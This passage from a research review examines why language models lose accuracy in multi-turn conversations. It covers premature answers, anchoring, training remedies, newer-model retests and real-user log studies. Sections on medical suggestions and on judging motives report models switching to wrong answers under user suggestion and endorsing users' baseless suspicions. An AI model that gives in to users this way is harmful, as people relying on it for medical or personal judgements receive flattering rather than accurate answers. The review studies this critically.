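| MAIGO | Errors carried from reply to reply | All four | Qwen2.5-7B | 67% → 84% | 53% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, training against premature answers and training against anchoring closed almost the same share of the gap. On Qwen3-8B, training against anchoring did about twice as well. The comparison is rough, because each team ran its own simulations and Chen and colleagues copied RLAAR's results from its paper. RLAAR's training also included code, which may explain why it did better than RLSTA on Code and Database. When Chen and colleagues told their trained model that it could abstain, its average rose from 74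 to 77 percent. Waiting may therefore help a little once a model has learned not to anchor, although the opposite happened with CCOPD.

RLAAR may also reduce anchoring. It rewards correct answers at the end of conversations that contain the model's own early replies, so the model can earn the reward either by writing better early replies or by ignoring bad ones. Only the experiment that removed the abstention reward shows which of these the model learned.

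The main alternative explanation for the gains on other tasks is general practice. Lin and colleagues provide the best check on this because they trained Qwen3-8B on math problems in several ways. The table shows the model's scores on sharded problems.

| Training | Math | Code | Database | Actions | Data-to-text | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 33.2 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 23.8 | 13.6 |
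| Imitating given final answers | 65.9 | 39.3 | 68.3 | 84.7 | 23.7 | 12.7 |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | 74.8 | 32.5 | 49.6 | 54.2 | 24.1 | 12.7 |
| CCOPD | 82.5 | 49.4 | 70.0 | 83.7 | 29.4 | 14.4 |

Imitation used the same conversations as CCOPD, did slightly better on Actions, and achieved almost the same gain on Database. The improvement on these two tasks is therefore not evidence for CCOPD's particular approach. The model may simply have learned to finish a conversation with a complete answer instead of responding only to the latest fact. This would fit the finding in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* that replacing earlier replies hardly changes Database scores on average.

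Math and Code provide better evidence that anchoring matters. Imitation didn't improve the Math score, even though the model had practiced on math conversations, while CCOPD raised it by 16.6 points. On Code, CCOPD raised the score by 16.2 points and imitation raised it by 6.1. The gain on Summary was too small to distinguish from chance.

Even on math, the benefit depended on the model. CCOPD raised Llama 3.1-8B's sharded math score by 7.0 points but Qwen3-4B's by only 1.7. On the other tasks, Qwen3-4B improved by an average of 15.9 points. If training removed the same habit from every model, it should have helped Qwen3-4B more on math, the task it was trained on.

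These results are evidence against the argument that training can't close the gap, at least for small models. The largest model trained in these experiments, Phi-4 in *Found in Conversation*, has 14 billion parameters, and the researchers trained no commercial models. The same training could help a larger model less, because it may already anchor less or may lose points for other reasons.

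## Repeat tests on newer models and other tasks

Developers have released several generations of stronger models since the original study. Repeat tests can show whether these models still score lower when a task is spread over several messages, and whether the drop also occurs on other tasks. Most of these tests measure only the drop in scores, but some measure a different failure, such as giving in to a user's wrong suggestion.

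### Later models on the original tasks

Laban's team reran the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6. The Decoder reported in February 2026 that the performance loss in multi-turn conversations had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent. The loss shrank most on Python problems, where some models lost only 10 to 20 percent. In the original study, GPT-4.1 had lost 25 percent on the Code task and Gemini 2.5 Pro had lost 30 percent.

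It is unclear exactly what the 33 percent measures. The headline says "up to" 33 percent, which would make it the worst result, but the article compares it with 39 percent, which was an average. The two figures may also have different baselines. The 39 percent is the fall from the full setting to the sharded one, whereas the article describes the new tests as a comparison of the sharded and concatenated settings. Concatenated scores in the original study were about 95 percent of full scores, so the older models' loss on that basis was about

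1 − 0.61 / 0.95 = 36 percent.

If the new figure also starts from the concatenated setting, the improvement is 3 points instead of 6. Microsoft's project page gives only the original 39 percent, and The Decoder gives no scores for individual models.

An independent test found a larger loss for one of the same models, GPT-5.2. Without the mediator that Liu and colleagues proposed, it lost 47 percent of its score on the four tasks graded as right or wrong, more than the much older GPT-4o-mini (38 percent). Its loss was even larger on Code, which is hard to reconcile with the reported gains on Python unless GPT-5.2 did not share them.

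GPT-5.2 was also less consistent in the sharded setting. Liu and colleagues ran every problem five times, and in the full setting all five runs had the same outcome on about 91 percent of problems. In the sharded setting this fell to 47 percent, so on more than half of the problems GPT-5.2 succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o-mini were 83 and 54 percent.

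The drop also persists in other tests of newer models. The eight models in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* kept about 60 percent of their single-message accuracy. GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 still lost points in the experiment that replaced earlier replies, though fewer than GPT-4o. The published results of the February update and the GPT-5.2 test confirm the drop in scores, but they don't show how early the models answered, so they don't confirm its cause.

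### How long findings about language models last

The effect could weaken in newer models, as findings about language models often do. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) summarises a study in which Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 language models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or had become much weaker. For example, the leading models now invent almost no references.

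Turner's summary gives no result for any multi-turn finding, so it can't show how much of this one remains. Judging by the base rate it provides, a typical finding about language models would have disappeared or shrunk substantially by August 2026, fifteen months after the May 2025 preprint. Old results for GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to current models unless someone has repeated them.

The newest models in the repeat tests include GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. None of these tests covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so they provide no direct evidence about the strongest models available in December 2026.

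### Goals that change partway through

According to The Decoder, Laban suspected that users who change their minds would cause steeper drops. Laban and two colleagues at Microsoft Research later tested such users. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned single-message problems into conversations in which the user can do three things:

- Reveal a detail. Someone looking for a restaurant in New York adds that they are vegan.
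- Revise a detail. They change New York to Brooklyn.
- Switch to a related task. Having found a restaurant, they ask to book a table.

The researchers describe what the user wants at turn t as

Iₜ = (fₜ, Cₜ, Cₜʳᵉᵛ, yₜ),

where f is the task, C its details, Cʳᵉᵛ the details revealed so far and y the correct answer. Revealing a detail changes only Cʳᵉᵛ, while revising one changes C and switching changes f.

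Each conversation is built backwards from an existing problem, so that by the last turn the user wants exactly what the problem asked for and the original answer still applies. A language model generates the earlier details and tasks, and a script then writes the user's messages, with set phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". Only the tested model's final result is scored.

The table shows accuracy in percent, with GPT-5.1 first and GPT-5.5 second in each cell. The user makes each kind of change twice. The tests included 200 math problems, 100 database problems, 100 search problems, and 50 software problems that required fixing real code.

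| What the user does | Math | Database | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States everything in one message | 98.0 / 99.0 | 72 / 80 | 49 / 65 | 72 / 86 |
| Reveals details | 97.0 / 96.0 | 72 / 76 | 45 / 46 | 50 / 80 |
| Revises details | 96.5 / 97.0 | 72 / 77 | 47 / 61 | 62 / 90 |
| Switches task | 87.0 / 87.5 | 59 / 65 | 45 / 62 | 0 / 82 |
| Does all three | 82.0 / 80.5 | 66 / 71 | 34 / 57 | 0 / 80 |

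The second row most closely matches the sharded setting. Across the four tasks, the average loss was about 10 percent for GPT-5.1 and about 11 percent for GPT-5.5, a third of the loss reported in the February update. Both models lost almost nothing on math, although Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 fell from 94.5 to 69.6 on sharded problems from GSM8K, the same collection.

Differences between the tests could explain this. The conversations with revealed details have only three turns, while a sharded problem often has more. The model can also infer from "Wait, I forgot to mention" that its last answer lacked something, a cue that a sharded user doesn't give. Tack and colleagues ran the models at their default reasoning setting, usually medium. The difference in results may therefore depend on how the user reveals the facts and on the reasoning setting, as well as on the model.

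Revising details is a fairly direct test of anchoring, because the model must drop a value it has already seen and any answer it may have based on it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 lost at most 2 points on math and 4 on search. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, small models gained up to 15 points from training on similar corrections, so they must have been losing points on them before. The newer, larger models seem to handle an explicit correction well. This result is weaker evidence about assumptions that the model invented itself, because the user never mentions those.

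Switching tasks did the most damage on math and databases. Premature answers can't be the main reason, because the script allows a switch only after the user has supplied everything the model needs for the current task. Losing track of the goal is a better explanation. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, a judge rated 98 percent of its descriptions correct after two revealed details, 96 percent after two revisions and 82 percent after two switches. The model solved 87 percent of the math problems after two switches, so misunderstood goals are common enough to account for all the problems it missed.

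Some of this confusion may arise because the scripted user mentions only what has changed, so after a switch the model has to work out which old details still apply. Accuracy also fell further when the user revealed or revised something after switching. Restating the complete current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's database score after switches from 65 to 75 percent, recovering two-thirds of the loss.

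The largest losses in the table are partly due to the test's limit on tool calls. Agents such as GPT-5.1 used up their 100 calls per turn before finishing the software problems. Fewer than 4 percent of calls ran or edited code, and the rest looked through files. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 received 200 calls because they hit the limit more often, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Some other differences are probably noise. GPT-5.5 scored 46 percent on search when the user only revealed details but 57 percent when the user also revised them and switched tasks, which should have been harder.

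Across all nine models, the combined changes lowered math scores by 16 to 23 percent. GPT-5.5 lost slightly more than GPT-5.1, so this test shows no sign of steady improvement from one model to the next.

### Questions that require looking up documents

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they reply, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Splitting a question across turns can then cause a second problem, because the system may search with an incomplete question and find the wrong documents. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, by Pranav Handa and Ariful Azad of Texas A&M University, separates this problem from the effect of the conversation itself.

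The researchers used 750 questions that require combining several facts, such as what year a *Real Housewives* series began, given only that it is set in the largest city in a certain radio station's state. They split each question into a vague opening message and a series of clues, then tested ten models with seven search methods and without search. They simulated the user and scored the best attempt as in the original study. The score, F1, measures the overlap between the words in an answer and those in the correct one, from 0 to 100.

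With search, the average score fell from 43.6 in the full setting to 38.5 in the sharded one, a loss of 11.7 percent. The concatenated setting splits this loss in two:

full − sharded = (full − concatenated) + (concatenated − sharded).

The first part is the drop in performance from rewording the question, and the second is the drop from spreading it over several turns. The table averages each part over similar search methods.

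| How the system searches | Full score | Lost to rewording | Lost to several turns | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the user's own wording (four methods) | 44.7 | 8.5 | −2.2 | 6.3 |
| With names or keywords taken from the message (three methods) | 42.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| No search | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Averaged over all seven search methods, rewording lowered the score by 5.8 points and spreading the clues over several turns raised it by 0.6. The average loss with search is therefore not evidence that conversation itself lowers the score. Spreading the clues probably has two effects that offset each other. The system searches again at every turn and can find documents it missed before, but the model has to combine clues from several messages. Without search, where repeated lookups can't help, spreading the clues lowered the score by 1.5 points, or about 7 percent of the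 concatenated score.

In 54,876 pairs of full and sharded conversations where both versions had retrieved all the necessary documents, the sharded version still scored 11.6 points lower. The system used the evidence less well in the sharded version, but anchoring may not be the cause, because the clues were also worded differently from the original question and the necessary documents could be scattered across several turns among irrelevant ones.

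Premature answers were common, but so were clarifying questions. With search, 44 percent of replies in the sharded setting were answer attempts and 41 percent were clarifying questions. In the *Real Housewives* conversation, Llama 3.3-70B prematurely gave the New York series' starting date in the second turn, before the user had mentioned a state or city. By the fourth turn, the conversation included the fact that the station broadcasts in Georgia, and the model correctly gave the Atlanta series' starting date, October 7, 2008. The study doesn't compare early and late answers across conversations, so it can't show how typical this recovery is.

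A recap test with three models provides some evidence against strong anchoring in these systems. The final message repeated every clue, and the system searched with that message alone. The three methods that search with names or keywords recovered 92 to 123 percent of the loss, even though the model's earlier replies were still in its input. The other four methods, whose searches depend more on the wording, recovered only 7 to 39 percent. As in the original recap test, the extra attempt may account for some of the recovery.

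The newest models lost the smallest shares of their scores. With search, Google's Gemma 4 31B lost 2 percent, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B 6 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna 9 percent, while the seven older models lost between 10 and 24 percent. However, the gap between Luna and the older model with the smallest loss, GPT-4o-mini, is negligible, and several of the older models are much smaller. Gemma's average fell only slightly, but its runs became less consistent. Its best runs improved, and the gap between good and bad runs nearly doubled.

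### Medical suggestions that turn out to be wrong

In some multi-turn tests, the model has all the facts from the start and the user then suggests other answers. *Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models this way, including GPT-5.2, using medical exam questions and published clinical cases.

Each question had one correct answer and several wrong ones. The researchers first offered only the correct answer and one wrong one. If the model chose correctly, they added another wrong answer in the next turn and asked whether it would switch. A model passed only if it kept the correct answer to the end.

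Small risks add up under this rule. Suppose a model chooses correctly 95 percent of the time and then keeps its answer 92 percent of the time in each of two further turns. It finishes with the correct answer in

0.95 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 80 percent of conversations.

On questions from the United States medical licensing exam, 14 of the 17 models did worse this way than when given all the answers at once. The average fall was 16.4 percentage points. When the researchers removed the correct answer, so the model should have kept choosing "None of the above", the average fall was 32.4 points.

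GPT-5.2 was much better than GPT-4o at sticking to a correct answer. On the clinical cases, its accuracy fell by 2.3 points, compared with 16.8 for GPT-4o. But its rate of correctly rejecting every option fell by 29.5 points, and GPT-4o's fell by 50. After first choosing "None of the above", models tended to accept correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, so they seemed to respond more to getting a suggestion than to whether it was correct.

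These models gave in to suggestions, which is nearly the opposite of anchoring. They also didn't answer prematurely in the usual sense, because the first turn gave the patient's complete case and later turns added only possible answers. The study is good evidence that conversation can make medical answers less reliable, but it isn't evidence for premature answering or anchoring.

### Follow-up questions from real patients

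For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected 2,437 real conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients, and tested five models on 238 of them. Each model received the patient's messages one at a time, with its own earlier replies in the history. GPT-4o compared each reply with the physician's and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The study reports the average scores out of 100.

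GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the patients' first questions to 59.0 on their third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. Wrong answers became about three times as common across the five models.

This decline may come from harder questions rather than from the models' earlier replies. A sharded problem stays the same throughout the conversation, but a patient's questions change, and patients may ask about the obvious concern first and the difficult exception later. Performance could therefore fall from one question to the next even if the model answered each one as well as it would have in a new chat.

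In the study, a wrong answer was also 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely after another wrong answer, depending on the model. Munnangi and Savage call this "error propagation", but differences between conversations could produce the same pattern. Suppose half of the conversations concern simple complaints, where a model is wrong 5 percent of the time, and half concern rare diseases, where it is wrong 60 percent of the time. Suppose also that an error has no effect on later answers. After a wrong answer, the conversation probably concerns a rare disease, so the next answer is wrong 56 percent of the time. After a correct or partly correct answer, the next one is wrong only 21 percent of the time. An error would therefore be 2.6 times as likely after another error, even without any propagation.

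To separate these explanations, Munnangi and Savage ran a control in which they replaced the model's earlier replies with the physicians'. With perfect replies in the history, harder questions should still be hard, but any harm from the model's own errors should disappear. Comparing the two conditions therefore gives better evidence about anchoring than the 16-point fall itself.

Even this control changes more than the model's errors. The patients wrote their follow-ups in response to a physician, not to GPT-5. If the physician recommended a medicine and the patient asked how long to take it, a model that had recommended something else would receive a question that didn't fit its reply. Putting the physician's reply back removes this mismatch as well as any mistake the model made, and it may add medical facts that help with the next answer.

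*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a paper at ICLR 2026, provides better-controlled evidence that errors lead to more errors, though in a different setting. It tested how many steps of a long task models can carry out correctly. Models became more likely to make mistakes when their input contained their own errors from previous turns, and the length of the input alone did not explain this. Making the models larger didn't remove the effect, but letting them reason before answering reduced it.

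The result suggests that newer reasoning models should be less affected by their earlier errors. This effect differs somewhat from anchoring, because a model can make new mistakes after old ones without reusing the content of the old ones. Reasoning also doesn't prevent the losses in sharded conversations, where DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking still lost more than a third of its score.

### Judging other people's motives

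People also ask chatbots why a colleague or partner behaved in a certain way. The model must rely on one person's account, which may omit or misrepresent important facts. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a test that Google Research built for this situation.

Several simulated characters act out a scene in which one of them has a hidden motive. The character playing the user then describes the events to a chatbot from memory, and the chatbot has to infer the motive. Another model compares the chatbot's conclusion with the motive the researchers assigned. Because the researchers know the real motive, they can measure whether the chatbot was misled, which would be impossible with most real disputes.

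Google tested 12 models and released a dataset of more than 20,000 samples, according to *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Models judged motives more accurately when they could observe the whole scene than when they heard only the user's version. They did worse still when the user's account was clearly biased, and sometimes endorsed baseless suspicions. More turns gave the models a chance to ask questions but did not necessarily help. The models tended to stay consistent with what they had said before and could reinforce their first misjudgement.

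Of the studies on other tasks, this one describes the pattern most like premature answering and anchoring combined. The model forms a judgement from an incomplete account, then keeps it as the conversation continues. But 凤凰网 gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. The user's bias could also explain the pattern. A user who believes that a helpful colleague is hostile will probably repeat that belief in later messages, and the model may keep the wrong judgement because it agrees with the user each time, not because it relies on its own first reply.

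One way to tell these apart would be to change the model's first judgement and leave the user's messages as they are. If the model returned to the user's suspicion anyway, its earlier reply would not be the cause.

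## Observations of real users and deployed chatbots

The simulated users in the original study always supply every fact and never give up. Real users may state everything at once, never mention a needed fact, correct the model, or quit. Records of real use can therefore show how often the conditions for premature answering and anchoring arise, which simulations can't. These records are weaker evidence about causes, because most have no known right answer.

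### Friction in conversations with Claude

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations sampled at random from the Claude website between April 25 and May 9, 2026. Anthropic ran the conversations through Clio, a tool in which a language model answers set questions about each conversation and groups similar ones. The five Stanford researchers wrote the questions and saw only the totals for each group, not the conversations themselves.

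Many requests were vague. On a scale of precision from 1 to 6, the most common score was 2, meaning a general direction with some context but little precision. This fits Herlihy and colleagues' earlier finding that almost a quarter of the requests in a public collection lacked an important fact. The Stanford team also rated how gradually users revealed context, the closest measure to sharding. This rating was 8 percent higher for high-stakes tasks than for trivial ones, but the team reports little else about it, so it remains unclear how many conversations resemble the sharded setting.

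The researchers define friction as any event that slows or blocks a user's progress toward their goal, including misunderstandings, incorrect outputs, unmet expectations, clarification loops and failed attempts. The labelling model labelled 49.7 percent of conversations as containing friction and then described where it came from. The last column of the table multiplies each share by 49.7 percent.

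| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The user, nearly always by leaving out details | 19.4% | 9.6% |
| The model, mostly through limited ability or invented facts | 38.6% | 19.2% |
| Both, when the user leaves out details and the model misinterprets the request | 42.0% | 20.9% |

The last row is the closest match to premature answering and covers about one conversation in five. However, the category doesn't record whether the user supplied the missing detail later or whether the model's later replies built on its misinterpretation, so it can't show how common anchoring is.

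Because the Claude conversations are private, Shao and colleagues illustrate their labels with conversations from WildChat. In one, a user asks for a comic video in which "the NK" answers the web's most common questions. The model assumes NK means North Korea and writes a whole script about it. The user explains that NK is the Night King, a villain from *Game of Thrones*, and the model writes a new script about him, keeping the show's title and format but dropping the North Korea jokes. The first script was a premature answer, but one short correction fixed it. The user saw the mistake at once and told the model, which the simulated user in the original study rarely did.

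The 49.7 percent figure probably overestimates failures. A clarification loop counts as friction, so sensible questions from a model could raise the total. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025) also reports that every model it tested found too much friction in chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system. The Stanford researchers checked their questions against their own judgement, using ten WildChat conversations for each question. They revised the wording until agreement rose from 56 percent to 100 percent, but they used the same ten conversations throughout, so the perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

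### Which corrections helped

Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7 percent of the conversations with friction. The labelling model classified friction as productive if it led to clarification, better understanding or improved output.

| What the user did | Productive outcomes |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
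| Checked for a misunderstanding, for example with a question (all such responses) | 67.1% |
| Corrected a misunderstanding or supplied what was missing (all such responses) | 61.8% |

Rewording the same request worked less well. Changing only the language led to an unproductive outcome in 19.8 percent of cases.

These results seem to conflict with the claim that models which take a wrong turn don't recover. In the recap test, GPT-4o corrected fewer than half of its failures. But a program checked those answers, whereas a model judged the Claude outcomes from the transcript alone, so a conversation could look productive if the user thanked Claude for a wrong answer. Different kinds of correction also suit different problems. Someone who corrects a factual error already knows the right answer, so that problem may be easier to fix.

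### How rarely chatbots ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined how people and chatbots reach a shared understanding. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label messages from WildChat, Microsoft's Bing Chat, and MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. On a small test set, the model's labels agreed fairly well with the researchers' own.

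| Behavior | With a chatbot | With a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant messages that ask for or offer clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant messages that give more than the user requested | 45% | 5% |
| User messages that correct the assistant or restate a request | 23% | 7% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |

A follow-up builds on an earlier message, as when a user asks for a longer story. Users have more reason than assistants to send follow-ups, so the ratio of 15.6 between users and chatbots doesn't by itself show that chatbots ask too little. The ratio of 1.7 between users and human assistants is a better standard, and by that standard chatbots send far too few follow-ups.

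The evidence on clarification is weaker. Human assistants clarified no more often than chatbots did. The paper emphasises that chatbots clarify a third as often as people, but this figure compares chatbots with their own users. The human assistants and chatbots also had different tasks, since much of MultiWOZ concerns bookings and travel, where an assistant knows in advance which details it needs. The clearest difference between the two kinds of assistant is that chatbots far more often give users more than they requested.

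Corrections and restated requests also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, they appeared in 12 percent of first turns, but in 30 percent of turns immediately after a turn that contained one. In Bing Chat, the rate rose from 8 to 32 percent. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as compounding failure. But signs of success clustered too, rising from 32 to 47 percent in WildChat and from 23 to 44 percent in Bing Chat. Both patterns could arise simply because some conversations are harder than others, as with the patients' follow-up questions in *ThReadMed-QA*.

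The researchers then trained a model to predict, from a user's message alone, whether the user's next message would signal trouble. Its AUROC was 0.61, only a little better than guessing. This suggests that trouble depends on the chatbot's reply as well as on how vague the request is, although a better model might predict more accurately from the same messages.

Researchers used a forecaster's predictions of trouble in conversations to select 1,740 real requests for a test of when chatbots should ask the user a question. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took the appropriate initiative on only 2.2 percent of the requests that seemed to need it. When the forecaster added an instruction to ask whenever it predicted trouble, Llama 3.1-8B acted appropriately on 54 percent of all the requests, compared with an average of 23 percent for the unaided models. The test measures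 only whether the model asks, so it doesn't show that the final answers improved.

Many people start again after a failure. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7 percent of sessions began by correcting or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes. Shao and colleagues found restarts in only 0.8 percent of conversations with friction, but they could detect restarts only within a single chat. When a user gives up and opens a new chat to repair the first, Clio treats the two as separate conversations and doesn't link them.

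### Failures that users don't mention

Users may also accept a bad answer or leave without comment. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for such cases in WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. In their main set of 168,563 conversations, the model judged that 29,640, or 18 percent, had failed to meet the user's goal. The user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong in 78 percent of these failures. Among conversations with more than one turn, the share was 55 percent, so counting complaints would miss more than half of the failures even there.

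In 63.5 percent of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message. A model can answer prematurely in such a conversation but has no later turn in which to anchor on the error.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then re-examined 1,038 of the failures. In 79 percent, it found that the chatbot had answered when it should have raised an ambiguity or asked for details. This label seems to be broad, so the figure is weaker evidence that premature answers cause failures than it first appears. Opus found that the chatbot had passed over a genuinely ambiguous request in only 45 percent of the failures, so in at least 34 percent it applied the broader label without finding that kind of ambiguity.

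Neither figure shows that answering too soon caused the failures. Potts and Sudhof did not ask the same questions about successful conversations, and chatbots so rarely ask users questions that in most successes they must also have answered without asking one. The sample also overrepresents rare kinds of failure by design, so its percentages don't describe failures in general. Opus predicted that 94 percent of the failures would persist with a more capable model, but that prediction isn't based on testing one.

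### Real people with known questions

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave people questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, so that each answer could be marked right or wrong. In the main study, 650 paid participants each answered nine questions with the help of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1-8B, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. They could write whatever they liked to the chatbot but couldn't copy and paste the question. For comparison, each model also received the full text of every question 50 times.

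The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the model alone, followed by the percentage from people who used it without first trying the question themselves.

| Subject | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary math | 99 → 92 | 88 → 86 |
| High school math | 85 → 70 | 64 → 62 |
| College math | 73 → 52 | 41 → 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 97 → 84 | 62 → 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 72 → 79 | 49 → 72 |

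On average, people using GPT-4o were 10 points less accurate than GPT-4o alone, but people using Llama were 6 points more accurate than Llama alone. People could sometimes recognise a mistake and choose a different answer, and Llama made more mistakes for them to catch. Simulated users in the sharded setting cannot raise the score this way, because it depends only on the model's answers.

In 34 percent of conversations, the person's first real message closely restated the question, the model answered, and the person submitted that answer. Laban and colleagues mistakenly cite this figure as the share of cases in which users revealed the entire instruction. The share who gave the whole question at the start could be higher, because the figure excludes people who restated the whole question but then rejected the answer or received none.

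Chang and colleagues also looked at more than 300 conversations in which a person using GPT-4o got a question wrong that the model always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o gave no clear answer in 43 percent of them and a wrong answer in 21 percent. In the other 36 percent it gave the right answer, but the person submitted a different one. Llama gave a wrong answer in 43 percent of its 116 comparable conversations, so bad guesses mattered more for the weaker model.

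In 69 percent of GPT-4o's failures, the user's first message did not closely restate the question. Many people asked something related but different, often leaving out critical information. This supports the view that missing facts cause errors in real use. But most of these failures did not involve a wrong answer from the model. Some people apparently settled on an answer before the model had given a clear one.

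### Whether simulations understate the problem

Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulations. *ChatBench* offers some support for this. When GPT-4o played the participants, it didn't reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. After it was trained on real conversations, the correlation between simulated and real accuracy on each question rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for chats with GPT-4o as the assistant. But the untrained simulator could put the complete question in its first message, so part of its advantage over real users doesn't exist in the sharded setting.

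The loss was smaller with real people, however. When people used the model, accuracy on elementary math was 7 points lower than for GPT-4o alone, whereas in the original study GPT-4o lost 26 points when similarly elementary problems arrived in shards. The participants could state the problem all at once, and they could often reject a bad answer, since people working alone solved about four in five of these questions. The sharded setting allows neither, so the 26-point drop is a poor estimate of what people lose when they have the whole problem in front of them.

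*ChatBench* gave its participants a finished question, so it doesn't show what happens to people who work out what they want as they go. The logs include such people, and they confirm that vague requests are common and that chatbots seldom ask for clarification. But none of these studies reran the logged conversations with all the user's facts in one message, so they can't show how much spreading those facts over several turns worsened the answers.

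Rerunning old logs would be difficult because many later messages respond to what the chatbot wrote, and people who leave early never supply the remaining facts. A cleaner test would be to give participants problems with known answers and randomly assign them to explain the problem either in one complete message or over several turns.
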